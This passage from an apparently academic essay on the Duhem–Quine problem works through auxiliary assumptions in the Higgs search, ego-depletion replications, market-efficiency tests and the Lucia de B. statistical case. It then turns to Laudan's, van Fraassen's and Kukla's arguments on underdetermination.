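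Cartwright spent a couple of years observing the Gravity Probe B team. In *Dethroning the Queen*, a chapter of *A Philosopher Looks at Science* (2022), she uses the project to argue that physics makes successful predictions only as part of a "motley assembly" of other knowledge. The team had to ensure that nothing they could not represent in a physics equation would affect the gyroscopes. To show this, they needed to know how the gyroscopes' spheres had been made, and they drew on engineering, chemistry and even management. As she remembers it, the design documents filled about forty feet of shelves, and only a small part was physics.

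She is right about how much knowledge the team needed, but some of it only helped them build the satellite. Good management made the experiment possible but is not a reason to believe its result. The polishing methods also mattered less as evidence than the measurements showing that the spheres were round. The patches give her opponents some support too. Something the team had not modelled affected the gyroscopes, and it turned out to be ordinary electricity. A believer in universal laws would have expected that kind of factor, although one such success does not show that physics can represent every missing factor.

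### The Higgs search

The physicists who looked for the Higgs boson had tested most of their auxiliaries beforehand, whereas the satellite team relied heavily on a correction they had worked out after the event. The Higgs was the last unobserved particle in the Standard Model, the accepted theory of elementary particles. It decays almost at once, so physicists at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) looked for the particles it should decay into. The theory did not give the Higgs's mass, but for any given mass it predicted how often the Higgs should appear and how it should decay.

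Earlier experiments had narrowed the range of masses the Higgs could have. A previous collider would have found it at 114.4 gigaelectronvolts (GeV) or less, and precise measurements of other particles suggested that it was lighter than 157 GeV. The LHC could detect it anywhere in the remaining range. If the LHC had found nothing, that would have counted heavily against the Standard Model's account of mass, whereas Challis's failure to notice Neptune counted for little. In July 2012, the teams running ATLAS and CMS, its two main detectors, each reported a signal at about 125 GeV. Each signal was five standard deviations above the background, the events that other processes would produce without a Higgs. Chance alone would produce an excess that large at a given mass about once in 3.5 million tries.

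Mättig and Stöltzner (2018), in *Model Choice and Crucial Tests*, explain how physicists kept Duhem's problem under control. Let T₁ be the theory with a Higgs boson and T₂ the theory without one. Using the same auxiliaries, the two theories give different predictions:

- T₁ & A₁ & A₂ & A₃ & … & Aₙ predict P₁, which agrees with the observation.
- T₂ & A₁ & A₂ & A₃ & … & Aₙ predict P₂, which does not.

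A defender of T₂ could replace A₃ with a different auxiliary, A₃*, so that T₂ also predicts P₁. But physicists had tested A₃ separately, under many conditions, and those tests count against A₃*. The defender therefore has to explain the results of the earlier tests as well as the new result.

Someone who blamed the detectors, for example, would have to explain how a fault could produce extra events at about the same mass in two machines of different design, and in more than one kind of decay, while both machines still measured familiar particles correctly. Physicists knew the mass of the Z boson very accurately from earlier experiments, so they could use it to calibrate the detectors during the search.

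Physicists also have to know how uncertain each auxiliary is. Suppose they expect 1,000 background events and observe 1,150. Random variation alone has a standard deviation of about 32, so the excess is 4.7 standard deviations. If the background estimate is uncertain by 3 percent, the excess falls to 3.4 standard deviations, and if it is uncertain by 10 percent, the excess falls to 1.4. A physicist who wrongly treated the estimate as exact would mistake a weak result for a strong one.

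A false auxiliary can distort the choice between two hypotheses even when both rely on it. Mättig and Stöltzner therefore seem to go too far when they say that comparing hypotheses with the same auxiliaries makes the choice almost completely independent of detailed theory. If the true background is 1,150 events and everyone believes it is 1,000, both predictions are too low by the same amount, but T₂ looks false and T₁ looks true. It helps to check the background separately, for example by estimating it from the number of events at neighbouring masses. A Higgs boson should produce a narrow bump at one mass, whereas a general underestimate of the background would produce an apparent excess at neighbouring masses too.

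They also set aside faulty cables and switches, because they think philosophers who stress underdetermination have something more interesting in mind. But simple faults can be very misleading. In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos from CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, had reached Italy about 60 billionths of a second sooner than light would have. They later found the main cause, a badly connected optical fibre, by checking their equipment. Most of their colleagues had expected an error because the result conflicted with so much other evidence.

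The number of auxiliaries matters less than how well scientists have tested them. Allan Franklin and Slobodan Perovic think an experiment is crucial only if a short argument with few auxiliaries connects the hypothesis to the result. Mättig and Stöltzner object that nearly nothing at the LHC would then count as crucial, because experiments there rely on many auxiliaries, which different groups test. If ten independent auxiliaries each have a 95 percent probability of being true, the chance that all ten are true is 60 percent. If separate tests raise each probability to 99.9 percent, that chance rises to 99 percent.

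This does not rule out theories that physicists have not compared. The signal counted strongly against the Standard Model without a Higgs boson, but it did not show that the new particle was exactly the one the Standard Model describes. Some rival theories contain several Higgs bosons, and in others the particle is made of smaller parts. When Mättig and Stöltzner surveyed physicists in 2011, before the discovery, the physicists were divided over whether the LHC would find the Standard Model's Higgs. By the autumn of 2012, after the discovery, fewer than 10 percent expected an alternative explanation of mass, although some alternatives were still consistent with the measurements.

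Mättig and Stöltzner nevertheless call the discovery a crucial experiment. They use the term for an experiment that decisively affects the development of a field and either adds a new concept or eliminates some of the proposed solutions to an important problem. Bacon and Duhem meant something stronger, an experiment that rules out every theory but one. The discovery did not meet that standard, and physicists did not treat the question as closed. They went on to measure the particle's spin and its decays more precisely, looking for any difference from the Standard Model's predictions.

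## Tests with weak auxiliaries in psychology, finance and a criminal trial

Physicists had tested most of the auxiliaries in the Higgs search before they used them. Researchers in many other fields have to rely on auxiliaries that are no more certain than the hypothesis, so a failed prediction gives them little reason to reject the hypothesis.

Suppose someone gives a theory a probability of 0.6 and needs four auxiliaries to test it. If each auxiliary has a probability of 0.99, independently of the others, the probability that all four are true is 0.96. By Strevens's formula, a failed prediction then lowers the theory's probability from 0.6 to 0.06. If each auxiliary has a probability of only 0.7, the probability that all four are true is 0.24, and the same failure lowers the theory's probability only to 0.53.

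### Meehl's schema

The American psychologist Paul Meehl thought that this was normal in the "soft" areas of his field, such as personality and social psychology. As Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, points out, each auxiliary there may be nearly as doubtful as the theory, so the chance that they are all true can be much lower than the chance that the theory is. In a companion paper, *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl 1990), he gives the logical form of a test as

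T & Aₜ & Aᵢ & Cₚ & Cₙ ⊨ (if O₁, then O₂)

One of his examples is a theory about how introverts and extraverts differ in their need for company under stress. A psychologist makes students anxious by telling them, falsely, that they got an F in an exam. She then asks them to make up stories about some pictures, and scores the stories for signs that they want company. The terms on the left are:

- T, the theory about introverts and extraverts.
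- Aₜ, auxiliary theories about the subject matter, such as that bad exam news makes students anxious.
- Aᵢ, auxiliary theories about the instruments, such as that the stories reveal a wish for company.
- Cₚ, the assumption that other things are equal (*ceteris paribus*).
- Cₙ, the experimental conditions, including that the psychologist's assistant gave the news as planned.

O₁ covers a student's introversion and the news she received, and O₂ is the predicted score for her stories. Meehl thinks the assumptions about anxiety and the stories are arguably as doubtful as the theory. The assumption that other things are equal may also be false. A student who usually gets As may not believe the news, or may be angry at whoever marked the exam, while a student who often fails may hardly care. Such reactions could hide a real difference between introverts and extraverts.

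Meehl adopted Lakatos's distinction between a theory's hard core and its protective belt, but he thought psychologists may protect a theory by blaming an auxiliary only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning that it has correctly predicted things that would be a "damn strange coincidence" if it were false. A theory of the weather gains little support from correctly predicting that it will rain in April, more from predicting which five days will be wet, and still more from predicting how much rain will fall on each.

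A precise prediction can count in a theory's favor even when it narrowly fails. Suppose one theory predicts a positive correlation, another predicts a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observed value is 0.4. Only the first prediction is correct, but Meehl would take the second theory more seriously, because it ruled out nine tenths of the possible values (−1 to 1) and missed by only a twentieth of that range.

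Few theories in soft psychology make such predictions. They usually predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two things are correlated, and Meehl thought that nearly everything in psychology is correlated with nearly everything else. In a sample of thousands of people, men and women gave significantly different answers to 507 of the 550 items in a personality questionnaire. If there is almost always some difference, a theory that predicts its direction has about an even chance of being right by luck. A success can then at most double the odds that the theory is true, for example by raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.67.

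More data makes this worse, because a psychologist who predicts only "some difference" becomes more likely to find one. In physics, a more precise measurement is more likely to show that a prediction of an exact value is wrong. *OK I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl* (2026) adds that psychologists who reject the hypothesis of no effect learn only that they have enough data to estimate a bigger model.

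### Ego depletion

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource. If so, people who have just used self-control should do worse on a second task that requires it. Hundreds of studies reported this effect, called ego depletion. Psychologists measure it with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In a 2010 analysis of published studies, researchers put *d* at 0.62, but others later concluded that small studies had inflated the figure and that the corrected effect was close to zero.

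Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tried to settle the matter with *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016). In 23 laboratories, 2,141 people watched words appear on a screen. One group pressed a button whenever a word contained an "e". The other did the same but had to ignore any "e" next to another vowel. Both groups then did a second task that required self-control. The effect size was 0.04, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15.

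Baumeister and Kathleen Vohs blamed the replication's first task. They argued that self-control means overriding a response, and that people new to the task had no habit to override. Dang (2016), in *Commentary: A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in the original version people first got used to crossing out every "e", then learned the harder rule, and also had to read text that was hard to make out. The replication kept only the harder rule.

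Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, replied that people under time pressure have to suppress an urge to respond to any "e" they see, and that earlier researchers had also used versions without the habit-forming stage. All but one of the laboratories had expected to find an effect, so sceptics had not designed the test to fail. Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory* doubted that Baumeister and Vohs would have questioned the task if the result had been positive. That suspicion is fair, but it does not show that the task was good. The complaint about the missing habit-forming stage led to another test, because researchers could put the stage back.

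Vohs helped to do so. Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, asked experts on ego depletion to suggest tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well those tasks would work. The 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people, using one of two procedures:

- In 20 laboratories, everyone crossed out every "e" on a page for up to seven minutes. On the next page, one group carried on and the other had to follow a harder rule. The experimenters then timed how long people kept trying to trace geometric figures, two of which were impossible, and counted their attempts.
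- In 16 laboratories, people wrote about a recent trip, and one group had to avoid the letters A and N. Everyone then answered questions such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

The overall effect (*d*) was 0.06, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.14. The result was 4.4 times as probable if there was no effect as if there was an effect of about 0.3. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30 percent of the participants under rules they had fixed in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08, statistically significant but still tiny.

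They had also checked one of the auxiliaries, that the harder first task took more effort. People given that task rated it as much more difficult and effortful than the others rated theirs, at 4.5 against 2.6 on a seven-point scale. The difference was far larger for the writing task than for crossing out letters. If effort uses up self-control, the writing task should have had the larger effect on what came next, but its effect was 0.01, against 0.12 for crossing out letters. Either effort does not have the predicted effect, or the questions about watermelons do not measure self-control.

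Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue for the second explanation. The questions come from a test that helps distinguish healthy people from those with conditions such as dementia, and people score well by giving typical answers, even incorrect ones. Englert and Bertrams also suspect that crossing out every "e" for 15 minutes is so boring that it uses up self-control in the comparison group too. And people who give up on an impossible puzzle may be making a sensible choice rather than running out of self-control.

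The objection to the watermelon questions is good, although experts on ego depletion had suggested those questions. The objection about boredom is weaker without a separate test, because it could explain away almost any failure to find a difference. Englert and Bertrams say they take no side on whether ego depletion exists.

Dang also helped run another replication, with different tasks. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) reports an effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories, and 0.16 after the researchers excluded people who might have answered at random. There may therefore be a small effect, but it would not vindicate the earlier literature. A study needs about 40 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.62, and about 1,600 in each group for an effect of 0.10. If the true effect is that small, most of the early studies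 were too small to detect it reliably, and many of their successes must have come from chance and selective publication.

By Meehl's rule, ego depletion's hundreds of successes gave less reason to defend the theory than their number suggested. The theory predicted only the direction of an effect, and journals were more likely to publish studies that confirmed the prediction. It was reasonable to blame the task in 2016, since the critics could name a specific fault. After the later replications, a defender of the theory needs a task that others accept in advance and that produces a clear effect in a large study.

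Some researchers have changed the theory instead. *Beyond the workplace*, an article about employees with abusive supervisors, describes ego depletion as impaired self-regulation after sustained demands, rather than the exhaustion of a resource. This drops part of what Lakatos would call the theory's core. But the new version does not explain the replications, because it also implies that people should do worse on the second task.

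### Stating the auxiliaries in advance

Psychologists now often preregister their studies, publishing their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. St Quinton and Trafimow (2025), in *The need to consider auxiliary assumptions in preregistration practices*, propose that psychologists list their auxiliaries too. In one example, researchers give people a threatening text to read to test whether feeling threatened makes them more prejudiced. They assume that people will understand the text, believe it and think it concerns them. If the researchers write these assumptions down beforehand, they may notice a flaw in time to fix it, and other researchers can see what they left out.

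A list of this kind would make it harder to choose which auxiliary to blame after seeing the result, but it does not make the auxiliaries true, and it leaves out any that nobody has thought of. In a well-known experiment, people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen between their teeth, which forces the face into something like a smile. Seventeen laboratories with over 1,800 participants failed to replicate this. *Studies reporting bodily feedback effects on motivation have poor evidentiary value* describes how other researchers then blamed the video cameras used to film participants in the replications. They reported finding the effect without a camera but not with one. However, the difference was only marginally significant, so this was weak evidence that the cameras were responsible.

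A false auxiliary assumption can also explain why a prediction succeeded. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported nine studies in which people seemed to sense future events. According to *Concerns About Replicability Across Two Crises in Social Psychology*, most psychologists questioned Bem's research practices instead of accepting that people can see the future. They had good reason, because precognition conflicts with physics, and researchers who run many analyses and report the best ones can get significant results even when there is no effect.

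Some neuroscientists explicitly use Lakatos to decide what a failed prediction shows. In *The neuroconnectionist research programme* (2022), Doerig, Sommers and colleagues defend using artificial neural networks, which learn by adjusting the connections between many simple units, as models of the brain. The programme's core is the claim that such networks are the best way to understand what the brain computes, and its belt consists of hypotheses about particular networks. When tiny changes to a picture make a network misclassify it but do not fool people, Doerig and colleagues treat the failure as a "signpost" to a missing mechanism, not as a refutation. They call the programme progressive because researchers have answered earlier objections, for instance by adding feedback connections that matched brain activity better. Later tests have been mixed. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues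 created images and sounds that a network processed almost exactly as it did natural ones, but people often could not recognise them. In 2024 Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf found that as networks grew and trained on more images, their behaviour became more like people's, but their match to recorded brain activity levelled off. Neither result refutes the core, which is so broad that it is hard to say what result would refute it.

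### Market efficiency and normal returns

Economists call a market efficient if its prices fully reflect the available information, so that nobody can use this information to earn more than the normal return for the risk they take. To test whether a market is efficient, an economist needs a model of the normal return. Eugene Fama, the economist who did most to develop the idea of market efficiency, called this dependence on a model the joint-hypothesis problem. In *Efficient Capital Markets: II* (1991), he concluded that market efficiency cannot be tested by itself.

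The simplest model of normal returns is the capital asset pricing model, which says that a share's expected return is

E(R) = R_f + β(E(R_m) − R_f)

Here R_f is the return on a safe investment, E(R_m) is the expected return on the whole market, and β measures how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose the safe return is 3 percent, the market's expected return is 8 percent, and a group of small companies has a β of 1.2. Their normal return under the model is 9 percent. If they earn 12 percent a year for decades, the extra 3 percentage points need explaining. Investors may have been underpricing small companies, in which case the market is inefficient, or small companies may carry a kind of risk that β leaves out, in which case the model is wrong and 12 percent is normal.

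Economists found that shares in small companies, and shares that were cheap relative to the company's assets, had returned more than this model predicts. In 1993 Fama and Kenneth French proposed a model with two more terms, one for company size and one for share price relative to assets. Fama thinks these terms probably reflect risk. Others, including Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, argued in 1994 that investors overpay for fashionable companies and neglect dull ones.

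If economists may add a term for every pattern they find, no pattern can count against efficiency. A physicist who assumes whatever wind force makes a banknote obey Newton's law runs the same risk. Even the simple model is hard to test alone. Richard Roll pointed out in 1977 that "the whole market" should include every asset people can own, including houses and their own skills, and nobody can measure the return on all of them. An economist who uses a share index instead adds another auxiliary assumption.

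The problem is much less serious over short periods. Suppose a company receives a takeover offer and its shares rise 20 percent in a day. If one model predicts a normal return of 9 percent a year and another predicts 12 percent, their predictions for a single day are about 0.04 and 0.05 percent, since a year has about 250 trading days. The choice of model hardly matters, and economists can check whether the price adjusts at once or keeps drifting afterwards. But over five years, the two predictions differ by more than 20 percentage points.

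Economists can also look for results that the two explanations predict differently. If shares in small companies return more because they are riskier, they should continue to do so after everyone knows about it. If the extra return comes from investors' mistakes, it should shrink as traders read about it and exploit it. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff examined 97 published patterns in share returns. Compared with the original data, returns were 26 percent lower between the end of that data and publication, which suggests that some of the patterns were partly luck. After publication they were 58 percent lower, which suggests that some of the patterns were mistakes that traders then corrected. The patterns did not disappear, so some of what remained may be a reward for risk, or a mistake that is costly to exploit.

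### The case of Lucia de B.

In March 2003 a court in The Hague sentenced a nurse, Lucia de B., to life imprisonment for killing or trying to kill patients in two hospitals. Suspicion had begun at a children's hospital, where eight patients on one ward had needed resuscitation. She had worked 142 of the ward's 1,029 shifts in that period, but all eight incidents happened during her shifts. The prosecutor asked a statistician, Henk Elffers, whether this could be a coincidence.

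Elffers assumed that an incident was equally likely on every shift, whoever was on duty, and that incidents were independent of one another. The chance that all eight would fall within her shifts is then

(142/1029) × (141/1028) × … × (135/1022) ≈ 1 in 9 million

He multiplied this by 27, the number of nurses on the ward, because any of them might have come under suspicion. That gave about 1 in 335,000. For two wards at the other hospital he got roughly 1 in 70 and 1 in 14. He multiplied the three figures together and reported a chance of less than 1 in 342 million. He noted that this did not by itself make her guilty.

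In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2008), Meester, Collins and colleagues, two of whom had been expert witnesses for the defence, explicitly treat the calculation as a case of the Duhem–Quine problem. The hypothesis was that the nurse's presence had nothing to do with the incidents. A very improbable result counts against it only if the auxiliaries are realistic, and several were not. More people die at night than during the day. A patient whom staff resuscitate on one shift may die on the next, so incidents are not independent. The mix of patients on a ward can change over time. Meester and colleagues also learned from asking around in hospitals that dying patients often seem to hold on until a nurse they like is with them.

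Such differences can change the figure greatly. Suppose that all eight incidents happened on the most demanding third of the ward's shifts, and that Lucia worked 30 percent of those shifts. The chance that she would be present at all eight is then about 1 in 18,000 instead of 1 in 9 million, before adjusting for the number of nurses.

Elffers also made a mistake in combining the wards. If a nurse has worked on 100 wards and has an even chance on each of seeing at least as many incidents as Lucia did, multiplying gives about 1 in 10³⁰, although nothing unusual has happened on any ward. One standard correction, which the statistician Ronald Fisher devised, asks how often three such figures would have a product as small as P by chance. The answer is

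P × (1 − ln P + (ln P)²/2)

For 1 in 342 million, this comes to about 1 in 1.6 million.

The calculation also used the incidents at the children's hospital, which had made people suspect her in the first place. Someone always wins the lottery, and it would be wrong to accuse the winner of cheating because the chance of winning was so small. Elffers multiplied by 27 to allow for this, but he could equally have multiplied by the number of nurses in the hospital or in the whole country. Meester and colleagues therefore used only the data from the other hospital. They also corrected the number of shifts Lucia had worked on one of its wards from one to three.

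| Calculation | Chance of so many incidents |
|---|---|
| Elffers's figure | 1 in 342 million |
| The same three results, combined by Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
| Second hospital only, treating its two wards as one | 1 in 260 |
| Second hospital only, allowing for differences between the wards | 1 in 45 |

Elffers had said he would reject coincidence only if the chance was below 1 in 1,000. Neither of the last two figures is that low, and both still depend on the assumption that all shifts on a ward are equally risky.

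These figures give the chance of so many incidents if only coincidence was at work, whereas the court needed the chance that it was a coincidence, given the incidents. The economist Aart de Vos tried to calculate this with Bayes' theorem. He started with odds of about 1 in 100,000 that Lucia was a murderer, then multiplied them by 7,000 for the incidents, 50 for toxic substances in two patients' blood, 5 for an entry in her diary and ½ because she had never confessed. This gave odds of 8.75 to 1, or about a 90 percent chance that she was guilty. Meester and colleagues thought such numbers could hardly be justified. But the calculation shows how much depended on the medical evidence. If the toxic substances had an innocent explanation, de Vos would have multiplied by 1 instead of 50, and the chance of guilt would have been about 15 percent.

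In June 2004 the court of appeal again sentenced her to life imprisonment. Its judgment relied on the other evidence and did not mention statistics. Experts later re-examined the medical evidence and concluded that a baby whom the court believed she had poisoned had probably died naturally. The Dutch Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008, and in April 2010 a court in Arnhem acquitted her of all the killings and attempted killings.

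## Whether the evidence leaves the choice between theories open

If a failed prediction does not show which assumption to reject, but scientists still agree on one, something else must explain their agreement. Some philosophers and sociologists have concluded that the explanation is social, such as scientists' careers, politics or loyalties. Mary Hesse, a British philosopher of science, wrote in 1980 that it was "only a short step" from Quine's view to explaining scientists' standards by "social rather than logical factors". The sociologist Harry Collins went further in 1981, claiming that "the natural world in no way constrains what is believed to be".

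In *Demystifying Underdetermination* (1990), the philosopher Larry Laudan argues that these conclusions do not follow. He also points out that Collins defended his claim with empirical evidence, which is odd if the world does not constrain beliefs.

### What logic permits and what is reasonable

Laudan's main complaint is that these writers treat whatever logic permits as if it were reasonable. Quine said people can hold any statement true "come what may". If he meant only that people can do this, he was right, but that implies nothing about how science should work. If he meant that doing so is always reasonable, he needed to show that no rule of good reasoning counts against it. Laudan says that *Two Dogmas* examines only one such rule, Popper's advice to reject theories that make false predictions.

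It is easy to make a theory compatible with a fact, but doing so can remove most of the theory's support. Suppose the cook whose thermometer read 97 °C in boiling water saves the hypothesis by giving up the assumption that thermometers are accurate. The cook can then no longer rely on the earlier readings that supported the hypothesis.

Scientists can better defend a theory that failed a test by finding a new auxiliary assumption with which it predicts the observed result, but Grünbaum showed that nothing guarantees a suitable one exists. Two theories that both entail a fact also need not end up equally credible. If their prior probabilities are 0.3 and 0.03, and the fact's prior probability is 0.5, learning the fact raises the theories' probabilities to 0.6 and 0.06.

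Laudan also thinks people confuse the claim that some rival to a theory always fits the evidence equally well with the claim that every rival does. The philosopher Nelson Goodman's example of emeralds shows the difference. Call a stone "grue" if it is green and first examined before the year 2100, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. A simple rule of expecting past patterns to continue therefore gives no reason to prefer "all emeralds are green" to "all emeralds are grue", but it does count against "all emeralds are red".

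Astronomy provides a less artificial case. Laudan grants that Ptolemy's Earth-centred system and Copernicus's Sun-centred system could account equally well for where the planets appear in the sky. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus has a full set of phases, like the Moon, which is impossible in Ptolemy's system. This ruled out Ptolemy's system but not Tycho Brahe's, in which the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles the Earth.

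Laudan thinks Quine's essay commits him to the view that every rival theory fits the evidence equally well, which would make a flat Earth as credible as a round one. He doubts that Quine would have accepted this, and notes that Quine later claimed only that many theories would probably be "tied for first place". Laudan reads the historian of science Thomas Kuhn in the same extreme way, because Kuhn held that the standards scientists share, such as accuracy and simplicity, are not enough to settle their choices. That seems unfair to Kuhn, since shared standards can favour one theory without settling what every scientist should do.

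Laudan's main counterexample is an eighteenth-century dispute about the Earth's shape. Newton's theory implied that the Earth's rotation makes it bulge at the equator, while followers of Descartes expected a sphere or a shape stretched towards the poles. The Paris Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru and Lapland to find out. On a flattened Earth, a degree of latitude is longer near the poles, where the surface curves less. By modern figures, a degree is about 110.6 kilometres long where the Peru expedition measured it and 111.5 in Lapland. The expeditions found that a degree was longer in Lapland, and both sides agreed that this favoured Newton.

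They were following a rule that Laudan states roughly like this: when two theories make conflicting predictions that can be tested without assuming either theory, scientists should prefer the one that predicts correctly. Anyone who accepted the rule had to prefer Newton's theory to Descartes's. Newton's theory still had rivals after the measurements, as Laudan acknowledges. Huygens's theory also implied a bulge, though a smaller one.

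The sociologist David Bloor argued from history instead. Scientists sometimes change their theories without new evidence and sometimes keep them despite new evidence, so he concluded that they decide for themselves whether a system of belief remains stable. Laudan compares this to arguing that surgery is never the right treatment for gallstones because it is not always necessary and does not always work.

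Hesse's "short step" has a different fault, which is that it draws a conclusion about why scientists accept a theory from the logical point that the evidence doesn't entail it. Finding out why they accepted it takes historical or psychological research. Hesse also assumed that whatever goes beyond deductive logic must be social, which overlooks ordinary rules for weighing evidence, such as preferring theories that have passed many different kinds of test.

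### Whether scientists could revise the rules too

Quine would have replied that those rules also belong to the web of belief, so people can revise them too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Laudan therefore cannot take them for granted in his case against Quine. A Cartesian could have kept Descartes's theory by rejecting the rule about conflicting predictions, and his new beliefs might have been reasonable by his new rules.

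The reply shows that Laudan cannot justify his rules without already relying on some rules. But being able to revise a rule is not a reason to revise it. A Cartesian who gave up this rule to save a single theory would also have had to give it up everywhere else he used it. Quine wrote that revising beliefs by considerations such as simplicity, "at bottom, is what evidence is". He and Laudan could therefore agree that the evidence favoured Newton, while disagreeing about whether the rules that support this conclusion have any authority beyond their place in the web of belief.

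This is not enough to establish what sociologists of science claim. The historians Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer argue that a community's rules constrain its members only as long as the members keep agreeing to them, and that social and political interests explain this agreement. Quine explained people's attachment to such rules by human psychology. Duhem's and Quine's arguments are compatible with both explanations, so the case for either has to come from history. According to the encyclopedia, even many philosophers who take underdetermination very seriously find the sociologists' case studies unconvincing.

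The dispute over the Earth's shape shows what kind of evidence would be useful. Laudan says that the scientists who collected the measurements generally sympathised with the Cartesian side, so their verdict went against their own preferences. That is not true of Pierre-Louis Maupertuis, who led the Lapland expedition and had already defended Newton in print. César-François Cassini is a better example. His father was the leading defender of the elongated Earth, yet around 1740 the son helped to remeasure a line through France and concluded that the Earth is flattened. To explain his conclusion by social interests, one would have to identify an interest that outweighed loyalty to his family.

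Longino's argument about values needs a much weaker premise than Collins's does. She claims only that scientists need background assumptions and that values can enter through these assumptions, not that the evidence leaves every theory open. The open criticism she proposes is a sensible precaution wherever more than one serious interpretation remains. But underdetermination shows only that values can influence the choice between interpretations, not that they must decide it. Archaeologists who cannot tell whether an early stone tool was used for hunting or digging, for example, can leave the question open or examine the wear on its edge.

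### Newton's theory with different velocities

Contrastive underdetermination can arise even when no prediction fails, because rival theories may predict the same things. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave an example in *The Scientific Image* (1980). Newton believed in absolute space, which stays the same whatever the objects in it do. Let TN be his laws of motion and gravity, and let TN(v) be those laws plus the claim that the solar system's centre of gravity moves through absolute space at a constant velocity v. Newton accepted TN(0).

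Giving everything an extra velocity v changes each position from x to x + vt after a time t. The distances between bodies stay the same, so the gravitational forces do too. Because v is constant, so do the accelerations:

d²(x + vt)/dt² = d²x/dt²

TN(0) and a version in which the solar system moves at 10 kilometres per second therefore make the same predictions, so no observation could favour either.

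Van Fraassen holds that science aims at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. Someone who accepts Newton's theory in this sense does not have to choose a value for v, the solar system's constant velocity through absolute space. Critics reply that empirical adequacy also goes beyond the evidence, since it covers observations nobody has made yet. Van Fraassen agrees that this is a risk, but thinks it is the smallest one that still lets people make full use of a theory.

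In *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, Acuña argues that the example reveals a superfluous part of Newton's theory rather than a real choice between rivals. Newton thought he needed absolute space because acceleration has visible effects, such as water climbing the sides of a spinning bucket. But physicists can define acceleration without absolute space, using only inertial frames, in which objects move steadily in a straight line unless a force acts on them. Suppose a train is at rest in one inertial frame and, ten seconds later, at rest in another that moves at 20 metres per second relative to the first. Its average acceleration is 2 metres per second squared, whatever the value of v. In this version of the theory, velocity through absolute space has no meaning, so van Fraassen's rivals no longer differ.

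The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that physicists may not always be able to remove the surplus in this way. John Earman gives two more serious examples. One replaces the gravitational force in Newton's theory with curved spacetime, although Norton thinks this is the same theory in a different notation. The other comes from general relativity, which allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived for ever could not tell apart. Physicists could hardly dismiss the shape of the universe as superfluous just because nobody can observe all of it.

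### Laudan and Leplin's argument

Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that such examples do not add up to a general problem. Singh (2022), in *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination*, sets out their three premises:

- What scientists can observe depends on their knowledge and instruments.
- Theories usually need auxiliaries to yield observable consequences.
- Auxiliaries change, because scientists reject some and add others.

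A theory's observable consequences can therefore change as well. Two theories that make the same predictions today may make different ones once scientists have a new instrument or a new auxiliary assumption, so any judgement that two theories are empirically equivalent is provisional.

Newton's theory illustrates how this could happen. Many nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels at a fixed speed through the ether. If the ether is at rest in absolute space, versions of the theory with different values of v predict different results for experiments with light. At a speed of 30 kilometres per second through the ether, about the speed of the Earth in its orbit, the bands of light in Michelson and Morley's instrument should have shifted by about 0.4 of the distance between them. Physicists later gave up the ether, so the new auxiliary assumption did not reveal v, though nobody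 in 1700 could have known that.

Laudan and Leplin also argue that two theories can have the same observable consequences and still differ in how much evidence supports them. Their example is continental drift, which they state as the claim that every region of the Earth's surface was once at a very different latitude and longitude. This implies that every region once had a different climate, and that the magnetism in old rocks points in a different direction from that in newer ones. Measurements of the rocks support the theory of drift, and through it the claim about climate, even though that claim alone implies nothing about magnetism.

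Suppose that drift has a probability of 0.3 before anyone measures the rocks, and that the probability that the climates changed without drift is 0.4. The probability of the claim about climate is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.58. If the measurements raise the probability of drift to 0.8, and bear on climate only through drift, the probability of the claim about climate rises to 0.88. A rival with the same observable consequences but no connection to drift would not gain this support.

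A correct prediction may also provide no support. In another of their examples, someone claims that reading scripture brings on puberty in boys. Researchers make 1,000 boys read it regularly from age seven, and by sixteen all have reached puberty. The claim predicts this result, but people who reject the claim would expect it too.

Critics can reply by comparing whole systems of belief, including their auxiliaries, instead of single theories. This also weakens the argument about drift, because there is no wider theory outside a complete system to support it. But it makes the problem more remote from scientific practice, since nobody has written down two complete systems and shown that they make the same predictions. Another reply is that a theory is in trouble if it has at least one equivalent rival at any given time, even if the rival changes. Potter (1996), in *Underdetermination undeterred*,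 contends that Laudan and Leplin miss the fundamental version of the thesis. Their argument also doesn't answer Longino's, because scientists who have to interpret their data now cannot wait for better auxiliaries.

The philosopher André Kukla tried to show in 1996 that every theory has equivalent rivals. Given any theory T, he constructs others, including:

- T′: everything T implies about observable things is true, but T is false.
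- T″: the world behaves as T describes when someone is observing it, and in some other way when nobody is.

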